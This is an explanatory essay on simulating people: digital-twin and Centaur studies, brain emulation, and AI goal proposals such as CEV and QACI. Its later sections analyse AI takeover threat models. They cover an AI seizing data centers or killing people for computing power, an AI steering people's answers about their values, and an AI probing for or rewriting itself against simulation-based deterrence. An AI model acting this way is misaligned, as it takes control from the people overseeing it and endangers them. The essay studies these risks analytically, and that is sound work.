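Models of particular people, which researchers often call digital twins, are now a business. Simile, a startup based on the interview study, has raised $100 million. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, gave a language model most of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The scoring gives partial credit, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

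The twins averaged 71.7%. People who answered the questions again a few weeks later averaged 81.7%, so the twins were 88% as accurate as the people. But random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% by the same measure, so the twins were slightly more than halfway from guessing to people's own consistency.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then checked how much the personal data contributed. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. They compared the full twins with models given less information about each person.

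| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins built from 500 answers were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts, and hardly more accurate than twins given no information about the person. People were 81.7% consistent on the earlier questions, which suggests that the twins could have been more accurate. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predict who will score higher than whom, but it is still low. Correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't, because twins can rank people correctly while missing their actual answers. If two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4, a demographic model might predict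 3 for both, and the full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly.

The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. They also often answered factual questions too accurately. In the study by Toubia and colleagues, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations. Asked whether they would take a vaccine that could kill but was less dangerous than the disease, about 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of twins.

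Peng and colleagues found no improvement when they switched to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) suggests a reason. The training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant makes its choices less like people's, and this effect is larger in newer generations. That study also found that adding details about a participant did not improve predictions of individuals. An AI building simulations of people could avoid the effect of assistant training by starting from a raw model, or by training on human answers as Park and colleagues did. Their extra training made the simulated sample more realistic in most respects, but its choices in economic games were no less rational.

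The most encouraging recent result comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026). In *Synthetic Personalities*, they built twins of 500 people from a German national survey that asks each person hundreds of questions. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, and their best correlation was 0.59, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. However, the test questions came from the same survey as the personal data, so many were probably similar to questions whose answers the twins already had, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies. More personal data helped, but with diminishing returns after the most informative three-quarters of the questions.

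Groups should be easier to predict than individuals, because individual errors can cancel out. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), an AI model predicted how groups answered new questions with 12% less error than a statistical model based on demographics. The questions came from families of surveys that the AI model had seen in training. But errors that all the twins share don't cancel out. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of their twins was about as close to the truth as a poll of ten real people.

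### Centaur and the randomness of human choices

Other researchers have tried to model human choices in general instead of particular people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

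For participants it had not seen, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made. The original language model gave 56%, and psychologists' models, each designed for one kind of experiment, gave 57%. These figures are geometric averages, converted from the error scores in the paper. Centaur also did better than both when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships looking for treasure to magic carpets.

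It is hard to know how good 64% is. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that in one of the main tasks no choice is objectively correct, so there is no direct measure of human performance to compare with. Oh and Gobet (2026) offer an indirect answer in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, and one with only 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur on familiar experiments. Making the model 23 times larger reduced the error by only about a tenth as much as training on human choices had. This may be because most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the choices themselves, which no model could predict, though the training method may also be a limit.

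On 18 experiments that were not in the training data, the larger models did much better than the smaller ones, with no sign of the improvement leveling off. More capable AI therefore seems to help mostly in unfamiliar situations. These situations also matter most when an AI has to predict how people would react to something new.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. Other critics suspected that it mostly continued patterns in each person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by hiding what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, and the models' predictions became worse than chance. So the models do use the content of the experiments, even if they don't explain anyone's thinking. For simulating a person, a more serious gap is that the data don't link each participant's choices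 across experiments, so researchers can't use them to learn how one person's choices in different situations fit together.

### The computing a brain emulation needs

A brain emulation would not require guessing a person's character from their answers. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed, which depends on how much detail matters. The last column of the table shows how many chips this would take if each performed 10^15 operations a second, ignoring memory and communication between chips.

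| What the emulation tracks | Operations per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Electrical pulses of each neuron | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Chemicals involved in metabolism | 10^25 | 10 billion |
| Proteins as well | 10^26 | 100 billion |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 |

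The estimates differ by a factor of 10^28, and nobody knows which is right. To estimate the computing power needed to simulate history, Bostrom used a figure of 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second, which is at the optimistic end. If simulating the electrical state of each section of a neuron is enough, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would reduce the number of chips needed from 10 million to 10,000, which a large company could easily afford. The same gain would make no practical difference if individual molecules matter.

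Even a perfect scan would not let an emulation predict exactly what someone will do next week. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a network of just three neurons can be chaotic. They argue that this needn't matter much, because real brains are noisy and still work. An emulation would succeed if it behaved as the original person might have. That could be enough for learning someone's opinions, but it is less useful for predicting a decision that could go either way.

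### Flies, mice and what a wiring diagram leaves out

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete, checked wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, which have roughly 140,000 neurons each. Computer models based on these diagrams correctly predicted how some circuits respond during feeding and grooming.

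Mice were much further behind. The largest detailed map covered one cubic millimeter of the part of the brain that handles vision, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contained around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the connections between neurons, and people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Computing was not the main obstacle. A simplified simulation of a whole mouse brain would need about 10^14 operations a second, which one modern chip can manage, and one or two terabytes of memory, which would take several chips. The largest mapped human sample was also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of a brain.

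A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but little about what the connections do. Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells but hardly any of their chemistry, so they give little information about which receptors a synapse has or which channels let electric charge in and out of a cell. These receptors and channels largely determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Much of the brain's signaling also happens outside the wiring, through chemicals that spread and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Because a person learns, an emulation needs the rules by which connections change as well as their present state.

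The nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Nearly 40 years later, simulations of the worm could reproduce only some basic behaviors. More computing power would not have closed that gap, because researchers lacked information about how the neurons and synapses work.

Researchers try to recover some of this by recording a living brain, but no method had captured more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. They also rarely have a recording and a wiring diagram from the same individual. Recordings alone often fit several models, so researchers have to stimulate particular neurons and see how the others respond.

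### What a hard takeoff would add

An AI that had improved itself could help with much of this by writing more efficient simulations and tracing neurons with fewer mistakes. Better imaging and AI tracing have already reduced the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion, so better methods could still save a lot of money.

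A smarter AI might also learn to infer what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning this relationship in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and applying it to larger brains. Like the learned surrogates in chemistry, this one would need examples to learn from. Somebody would have to do the animal experiments and check that the relationship still holds in people.

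To scan a whole human brain, microscopes have to image it at a resolution fine enough to show synapses, which would produce over two billion terabytes of data before compression. An AI could design faster microscopes, but it would still have to get them built. Present methods also destroy the brain, so nobody could survive being scanned with them. People who died years ago can't be scanned if nobody preserved their brains.

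For living people, a takeoff would improve behavioral models more quickly. An AI could interview millions of willing people at once, ask much better questions than today's interviewers and notice more in the answers. But each interview contains only a small part of what a person knows. Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that the interviews in the study by Park and colleagues ran to about 6,500 words each. At a generous ten bits a word, recording a billion bits would take some 15,000 interviews of that length, or 30,000 hours of talking, even if the person never repeated anything.

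This comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because much of what anyone remembers is common knowledge that an AI already has. Predicting someone's vote also doesn't require knowing their first teacher's name. An AI with far more insight could probably infer a great deal from a short conversation, but not everything, since two people can leave identical records and have different memories. If only a few letters survive from someone, a vast number of possible people could have written them. More computing power would let the AI imagine more of these people in more detail, but it would not show which of them wrote the letters.

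### Whether a simulated person would be conscious

An accurate emulation raises an ethical problem that a survey model probably doesn't. If conscious experience depends on what the parts of a brain do, not on what they are made of, a faithful emulation of a person would be conscious. It could suffer, and deleting it might be like killing someone. The philosopher John Searle rejected the view that such an emulation would be conscious, comparing it to expecting a simulated rainstorm to leave everyone drenched. There is no agreed test for whether an emulation is conscious.

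Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave such questions aside, but they consider the well-being of emulated people. They suggest that an emulated person might find a crude virtual world confining, and that long-running emulations may need a convincing one. Bostrom later warned in *Superintelligence* of "mind crime", in which an AI that is only trying to predict real people creates and discards huge numbers of conscious simulated ones.

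Using behavioral models would not necessarily avoid the problem. Today's twins seem to predict answers from demographic patterns and general knowledge, but a far more capable AI might predict a person's answers most accurately by working through that person's thoughts in detail. Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 looking for a test that could reliably certify some computations as *not* being people, so that an AI could run only those. Such a test could be useful even if it failed to certify many computations that aren't people, but nobody has found one.

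The objection also applies to developing emulations. Engineers can't tell whether an emulation is faithful without running it, and the early versions would probably have faults. A faulty emulation of a person might be confused or in pain, and perhaps unable to tell anyone. Practicing on mice first would reduce the risk to people, but an emulated mouse might be able to suffer too.

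## Taking an AI's goals from simulated people

Some plans for safe AI might need simulations of people despite these risks, because they make an AI's goal depend on what people would want if they could think longer and under better conditions. Programmers could easily get the goal wrong if they wrote it directly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A sensible list of moral principles would be a less absurd goal, but it would leave out most of what people care about and make the programmers' moral mistakes permanent.

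The usual form of indirect normativity avoids such a list by having the AI value whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Yudkowsky, Christiano and the researcher Tamsin Leake have each tried to specify those conditions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in another sense he wants B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. In this case, one can find it by correcting a single false belief. If the question were how to program a superintelligence, Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in the person who answered.

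Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to everybody. The AI's goal is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. The programmers specify these conditions and how to combine the results, without supplying any moral opinions of their own. The AI then has to predict how each person would change, starting from a full readout of their brain or an approximate model of their mind. It also has to predict how people would influence one another.

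These predictions could fail in several ways, so the AI keeps track of three quantities. Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, for example if someone would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if they didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now.

The AI acts only where many people's volitions agree. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so 10% of people with a strong, clear wish could outweigh 60% with a weak, muddled one. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying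 existing cheesecakes. He was reconsidering some of these rules before he finished the paper.

CEV is meant only as a starting point. The AI's first task is to work out what program humanity would want it to run, which might be a better version of CEV or something else. Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a judge from 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying and might have vetoed it.

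### Christiano's formal definition

The description of CEV is far too loose for anyone to turn into a program. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a goal of this kind precisely. His proposal has three parts:

1. Programmers make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. They specify a virtual environment in which the modeled person can think for centuries, with an extremely powerful computer to help.
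3. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the person eventually produces. (A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is.)

The goal is well defined even if nobody runs this simulation. The AI only needs to form beliefs about what the result would be and act on them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* sets out the same idea, defining the utility of a world as how good a person would judge it to be after idealized reflection. The AI should take the action with the highest expected utility, so it can use probabilities when it doesn't know what the person would judge.

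Christiano claimed only that the definition was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

Its precision also hides some moral choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a 2023 essay, points out that the programmers must decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, and that each decision could change the verdict. Even deciding whether to include hunger is difficult. Hungry people tend to be less generous and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave it out. But being able to suffer from hunger may be part of why people care about others who are hungry. A more powerful AI could calculate the consequences of either choice more accurately, but the programmers would still have to judge which one was right.

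The essay considers the hopeful possibility that the right values might be so compelling that almost any mind would find them given enough time. It argues that relying on this would be too risky, because a slightly wrong utility function can have very bad results when a powerful AI maximizes it. For example, what people say about their happiness is a decent guide to it in ordinary life, but an AI that maximized these reports could force everyone to say they were delighted.

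### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Leake's plan avoids specifying a brain by pointing to a real person at a particular time. It is the leading candidate for a goal at Orthogonal, a research organization that wants first to define a good formal goal and then to design an AI that pursues it. Leake and Persson worked out the mathematics of the plan, which they call the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). It works roughly as follows:

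1. Before anyone launches the AI, a person's computer generates a huge file of random data. The file is so long that an identical one is very unlikely to exist anywhere else.
2. The AI's goal refers to what this person would have done if the file had contained a readable message instead, asking for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The person would have had about a week to save an answer.
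3. The answer can be a scoring rule, or a new message for the same person to receive in another imagined week. A hundred years of thought would take about 5,200 weeks, with each week's notes going on to the next.
4. The AI chooses an action that it expects the final rule to score highly, outputs the action and stops.

The person can also arrange to work on the same question in several imagined weeks, in case a truck hits them in one.

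The programmers supply the random file, a digital signature that marks genuine answers, and a large amount of data that helps identify our world, such as a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code. The AI has to infer the rest. Formally, it considers every universe that a program could compute, looks for those containing the file, changes the file's contents, and follows what happens until an answer appears.

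No computer could carry this out. Leake answers in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* that the AI would make reasonable guesses, much as people can guess what a friend is thinking about without calculating the history of the universe. It could also ask people for help. This is plausible for one week and one ordinary question, and researchers could test such guesses by giving a real person a question for a week. They could not test a chain of thousands of weeks this way, and small errors early in the chain might change everything after them.

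QACI sets the imagined weeks before the AI's launch so that the AI can't influence the answers. An AI that gets its values by asking living people can influence what they say, and it may prefer answers that are easy to satisfy. For example, a household robot that isn't sure whether its owner wants a tidy kitchen or elaborate meals could ask, "You'd like the kitchen tidy, wouldn't you?" because tidying is easier. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies when this problem arises and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

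### Acting before the goal is known

An AI with any of these goals would face the early-stage problem of having to act before it could work out in detail what the goal implied. Its first simulations of people would probably be poor, since today's often get even survey answers wrong. The AI might know it was unsure of the verdict, or it might be confident and mistaken.

Yudkowsky sensibly proposes that when people's volitions are too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. But this rule doesn't help if a bad simulation gives a clear, confident answer, because the AI then has no reason to call anyone. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought CEV was far too ambitious for a first attempt at powerful AI.

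QACI has a more alarming version of the problem. The AI's only goal is to find an action that scores highly, which more computing power would help it do. Leake accepts that such an AI would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone to get that power. The people whose values the plan was supposed to serve would die before the AI had worked out what those values were.

Leake's remedy is to confine the AI so strictly that it can affect the world only through its one chosen action. Leake expects this action to be building and launching a second, better AI, so the whole early stage depends on a single decision that people may be unable to reverse. A reader of the dialogue objects that the first AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the plan to work. The reader would prefer a system whose abilities people could increase gradually, and only as far as necessary.

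### Whether a short early stage is a safe one

People who expect a hard takeoff can reply that the early stage would hardly matter, because the AI would soon simulate people well and could then correct its earlier mistakes. This is a good reply if the AI does little in the meantime, or only things it can undo. A few weeks of delay would be a very small loss compared with getting the whole future right.

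However, the stage's length is a poor measure of its danger. An AI can launch a successor in a moment, and if the successor has a slightly wrong goal, better simulations will only help it pursue that goal more effectively. A hard takeoff would also put some of the most important decisions in the period when the AI understood its goal least. In a soft takeoff people would at least have time to notice mistakes, though they might catch only the obvious ones, since they would have no correct verdict to compare with the AI's.

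Gaining power can itself be irreversible. An AI that rents some chips can give them back, and the owner can refuse to renew the lease. But if it takes control of so many data centers that nobody can stop it, people have to rely on it to return them. Whether it does depends on its goal, and it took the data centers in order to work out what that goal is.

An AI that was unsure of its goal might still take computing power and money, because they are useful for almost any goal. It might consider this the cautious choice because it keeps its options open, but it would leave everybody else with fewer options. The AI would hold back only if it gave enough weight to the possibility that people would object to the taking itself. Yudkowsky's rule that objections need less agreement than positive plans would help, provided the AI could predict the objection.

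The reply also assumes that a more powerful AI could simulate people accurately, even though more computing would not recover memories that nobody recorded.

### Estimating the verdict without a full simulation

An early AI may be able to predict many objections without simulating anyone in detail. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but far too large for any computer to find by counting. Mathematicians can still estimate it by dividing 2^(2^100) by its natural logarithm, with an error of only about one part in 10^30. This gives roughly the first 30 digits of the answer, though we have no practical way of telling whether it is odd or even.

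Some parts of a simulated verdict may be easy to predict. An AI doesn't need to simulate centuries of moral philosophy to predict that people would not want it to kill them, or that they would object if it seized every data center. Other parts may be much harder, such as whether people would, after a thousand years of thought, prefer a huge population of happy people or a smaller population of even happier ones. An early AI might have no good way of telling which.

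The AI could keep people safe, leave them free to think, avoid closing off their options and follow their conclusions when they reached them. This defends indirect normativity better than the promise of a short early stage does, because it applies before the AI has gained any power. Christiano later moved in this direction, suggesting that an AI's goal be defined by what real people conclude while the AI protects them, instead of what a hypothetical person would conclude in a virtual world. That requires much less simulation, but it brings back the problem of influence, since the AI would be living among the people whose conclusions determined its goal. His later version therefore needs a way to detect whether the AI has tampered with their thinking.

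The comparison with primes is too favorable to the AI in one way, because mathematicians have proved how accurate their estimate is, but nobody has a similar theorem about what people would conclude after centuries of thought. If an AI assigns a 70% probability to a verdict, that probability is also an estimate.

### When waiting is better

Suppose an AI could release a genetically modified mosquito that would wipe out every mosquito species that carries malaria. It is 70% sure that people would approve after full reflection, but they might object, perhaps because they valued the species or feared for the animals that eat them. Nobody could undo the release. The AI could instead hand out bed nets while it improved its simulation, and then do what the simulated people decided.

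We count a release that people would approve of as worth 100, one they would object to as −100, and using nets forever as 0. If the AI waits and then releases the mosquito with people's approval, the result is worth 90, because some people die of malaria during the delay. For now, we assume that the later verdict is always right.

| Action | People would approve (70%) | People would object (30%) | Expected value |
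|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −100 | 40 |
| Use nets, then follow the verdict | 90 | 0 | 63 |
| Use nets forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better than releasing now, which is better than never releasing. By waiting, the AI loses 10 points in the 70% of cases where people would approve, an average loss of 7. But it avoids a loss of 100 in the other 30% of cases, an average gain of 30.

In general, let p be the chance of approval, L the loss from a release that people would object to, and c the cost of the delay. Waiting is better when

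c < L(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.7 and L = 100, waiting is better if the loss from delay is less than about 43. With p = 0.99, it is better only if that loss is less than about 1.

If the early stage would last only a few days, as defenders of the hard-takeoff reply expect, the AI would lose very little by waiting. The shorter the stage, the less reason the AI has to do anything irreversible during it. With a delay penalty of 0.1, for example, it should release the mosquito immediately only if it is more than 99.9% sure of approval.

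An overconfident AI would still act too soon. Suppose the delay again loses 10 in value, and a poor simulation makes the AI 99% sure when the evidence supports only 70%. The AI would calculate an expected value of 98 for releasing now and about 89 for waiting, so it would release. At 70%, the expected values are still 40 for releasing now and 63 for waiting.

Waiting is also less valuable if the later simulation makes mistakes. If the simulation is right 90% of the time, whichever verdict is correct, waiting is worth about 54. At about 75% accuracy, waiting no longer has an advantage. An AI has less reason to wait if the takeoff is unlikely to make its simulations of people much better.

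Finally, waiting may itself be dangerous. Another irreversible act, such as taking control of the world's data centers, might have the same pay-offs but also stop a rival AI from causing a disaster worth −100. Waiting would then be worse than acting if the disaster had more than about a 14% chance of happening during the delay. The AI would have to estimate this chance too, and if it overestimated the threat from rivals, it would seize power when it should have waited.

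## Using the possibility of simulation to influence an AI

An AI that had seized power might still leave people alive if it wasn't sure that its world was real. In 2007 the blogger Rolf Nelson proposed creating this doubt on purpose. He meant it as a last line of defense in case people failed to give the AI good goals and could no longer stop it.

### Nelson's promise

Nelson imagined two possible futures. In one, people build a friendly AI, which wants what they want. In the other, they accidentally build a rogue AI that cares only about working out some number to 400 decimal places, and would turn the whole Earth into computers to do it. His plan has four steps:

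1. Before anyone knows which future will happen, people publicly promise that if they get a friendly AI, they will ask it to recreate the rogue AI they might have built.
2. The friendly AI gives this copy the goals, beliefs and observations that the original would have had.
3. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, the friendly AI switches it off before it can finish its calculation. If the copy spares people, it gets to finish.
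4. In the other future, the real rogue AI reads about the promise on the internet. It can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, so it may decide that sparing people is safer.

Nelson also suggested a vaguer promise, in which people would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then act as if they had made that one.

Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, notes that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar scheme in 2004, aimed at a person called Dr. Evil. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should give in, but was not entirely comfortable with this. Nelson admits that no human would be moved by such an argument and asks only whether an AI might be.

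He worked out the arithmetic in a draft on the same blog. Taking over without regard for people is worth 1 to the AI, and sparing them is worth 0.999, because people use up very little of what it wants.

| What the AI does | If it is real | If it is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over without regard for people | 1 | 0 |
| Takes over but spares people | 0.999 | 0.999 |

If p is the probability that the AI is a copy, ignoring people has an expected value of 1 − p, and sparing them has a value of 0.999 whether or not the AI is a copy. The AI should therefore spare people if p is above 0.001. The threshold is this low only because the AI is asked to give up so little. If it had to give up half of what it wanted, p would have to be above 0.5.

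To see what probability an AI might assign, Nelson considered a version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It compares all the computer programs that could have produced its observations, and halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. In his example, Alice would build a friendly AI and Bob would build a rogue one by mistake, and they toss a coin to decide who goes ahead. One program describes the world where Bob won, and another describes the world where Alice won and her AI simulated Bob's. The two programs are nearly the same, except that the one for Bob's world has to pick out the first powerful AI in history, and the one for Alice's world has to pick out the second. If the program for Alice's world were ten bits longer, it would be about a thousandth as likely as the other, so the agent spares people as long as the difference is less than about ten bits.

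This is a neat result about an agent that nobody will ever build, and Nelson didn't claim much more for it. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson concedes that people would have to be pretty lucky for the plan to work. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its programmers might have built in the assumption that its world is real. Nelson still thought the plan might be worth trying, given the stakes.

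### How accurate the simulation has to be

The copy must observe the same things as the original, so somebody has to simulate everything the original would have seen. Nelson noted that this is possible only if the universe allows such simulations, though he wondered whether a box that supplied the right inputs might be enough.

In a 2010 online forum discussion, one reader objected that the plan fails if accurate simulation takes a lot of computing power. Another replied that an AI inside a simulation has never seen the real world, so it doesn't know how much detail to expect. If the simulated world is less detailed than the real one, the AI will expect less detail. The first reader answered that an AI that had rapidly improved itself might notice small inconsistencies. It might also work out that detailed simulations are impossible in any universe like its own, and conclude that it probably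 isn't in a simulation. The other reader suggested editing the AI's memory whenever it became suspicious, but that would be difficult if the AI kept redesigning its own memory.

The reply about detail is good, but it can't rule out contradictions within the simulated world, which an AI could find without having seen any other world. Nelson reports the writer Gwern's suggestion that an AI might use more and more computing to see whether its world could keep up. The simulator would then have to fake the results or deter the AI from trying.

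However, the plan can work even with a surprisingly bad simulation. Suppose an AI initially thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and knows that it would find a flaw in 99% of simulations. If it searches and finds none, the probability that it is simulated drops from 50% to about 1%, still ten times Nelson's threshold. It could safely ignore the promise only if it would detect more than 99.9% of simulations. If it had started at 1%, detecting about 90% would be enough. The behavior of the copies that find a flaw matters little, since their purpose is to influence the original.

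This standard is much easier to meet than the one for designing a molecular machine, where a single wrong part can make the whole machine fail. But Nelson's plan still depends on simulations that nobody can produce today, and it would work only if a rogue AI believed that someone would eventually produce them.

### A mature civilization and a young AI

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) gives the simulators far more time and resources. In this scenario, people build a friendly superintelligence, spread across a large part of the universe, and use a small part of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, an AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does.

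To earn a reward, the AI has to prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people alone, and change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people. It must do this while it is still young, meaning clever enough to take over the world but not yet clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated, and it may not try to find out first. An AI that complies gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that refuses gets at best a server to run on.

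A real AI that complied could still take the rest of the universe. It would gradually become confident that it was real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much space, but by then it would have made itself unable to harm people.

Unlike the use of simulation to design machines, this plan does not need a hard takeoff. It only requires that accurate simulation become possible eventually, even if that takes a million years. If it never does, Matolcsi suggests that the civilization could instead set aside real planets, wait for life to evolve there and build AI, and observe it with tiny robots. A hard takeoff would probably make the plan less likely to work, because the AI might have only days to bind itself before it became able to recognize a simulation.

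The arithmetic differs from Nelson's because the reward is larger than the sacrifice. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values every planet equally. Sparing people loses it one planet if it is real and gains it ten if it is simulated. If p is the probability that it is simulated, it should spare them when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which is true when p is above about 9%.

The probability p that the AI is simulated depends on how often civilizations succeed and how many simulations the successful ones run. If half succeed and each of these runs two, there are two simulated AIs for every real one that takes over, so p is two-thirds. If only 1% succeed, each must run ten simulations to bring p just above 9%, and must give away 100 planets in total. In general, if a fraction w of civilizations succeed, each must offer more than (1 − w)/w planets in total. Even if only one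 in a billion succeeds, that is about a billion planets, which a civilization that owned many galaxies could easily spare.

In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Soares argues that the true fraction could be far smaller. Plausible luck might not be enough to save a civilization badly unprepared for advanced AI. If the survivors' share of possible histories is below about 1 in 2^75, or one in 40 billion trillion, everything they owned would not be enough to buy the losers a single star. Matolcsi replies that the survivors don't have to be close copies of the people alive today. They could descend from a history that diverged 200 years ago, or from any civilization similar enough to have had the same idea. This makes extremely small fractions much harder to believe, though nobody has a good way to estimate the true one.

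An AI that spares people may also have to give up more than a planet. The quickest way to launch probes into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so sparing people could delay the launch. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. For an AI that cared about this, ten planets would be far too small an offer. But three galaxies are only about one part in 5 billion of what can be reached, so the simulators could raise their offer to match.

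Even a successful offer would not protect everybody. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each person killed during the takeover, but he expects an AI in a hurry to accept the reduction if killing people made it more likely to win.

### Keeping the promise

Both plans rely on survivors to spend resources on something that no longer benefits them. They also rely on the AI believing that anyone will be able to do so. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) considers this second requirement the weak point of Nelson's proposal. A rogue AI may doubt that a friendly AI will ever exist, that Nelson will have access to it, or that it will be able to model the rogue AI correctly.

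One of Matolcsi's readers compared his promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the child would ignore once grown up. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. Another reader argued that the AI doesn't need to be certain, because it would still want to comply if it thought the promise had an even chance of being kept. This is right if the offer is generous enough, since halving the chance that the promise is kept only means that the simulators have to offer about twice as much.

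### An AI that makes itself ignore the simulators

One participant in the 2010 discussion thought that a rogue AI could defeat Nelson's plan by changing its own code, before it looked at the outside world, so that it could not understand such threats. Another worked out when this would be worthwhile, using three probabilities:

- Pb is the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it converts the Earth into computers.
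- Pg is its chance of finishing if it spares people.
- Pn is the probability that it is *not* simulated.

An AI that has changed its code always converts the Earth. It succeeds only if it is real, so its overall chance of success is Pb·Pn. An AI that leaves its code alone spares people and succeeds with probability Pg in either case. It should therefore change its code only if

Pb·Pn > Pg

If Pb is 0.99 and Pg is 0.9, for example, Pn has to be above about 0.91. The AI would change its code if it thought there was less than a 9% chance of being simulated.

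With Nelson's values, 1 and 0.999, Pn has to be above 0.999. This is the same threshold as before, so if Pn stays fixed, the AI gains nothing by changing its code, because it would only be making itself do what it already had reason to do. The change helps if the simulators respond to it. They might examine the code of a stubborn AI, see that threatening it was pointless, and not simulate it. An AI with such code could then be sure it was real. The simulators can prevent this by simulating stubborn AIs anyway and switching them off, but they have to be willing to run simulations that they know will fail.

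Matolcsi mostly avoids the problem by making an offer instead of a threat. Soares argues that a sensible agent ignores threats because nobody gains by threatening an agent that never gives in. Ignoring offers, by contrast, would just lose the AI some planets. The difference between an offer and a threat is less clear for an AI that cares only about its own survival. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a friendly successor, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. He considers this an offer too, because a simulated AI would not have existed without the simulators, but the AI might see it differently.

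### Goals that count only the real world

Nelson's reward is worthless to an AI with certain goals. For example, an AI that wants real paperclips may not care how many a simulated factory makes. It can reason that it should take over, because its actions can affect the number of real paperclips only if it is not in a simulation.

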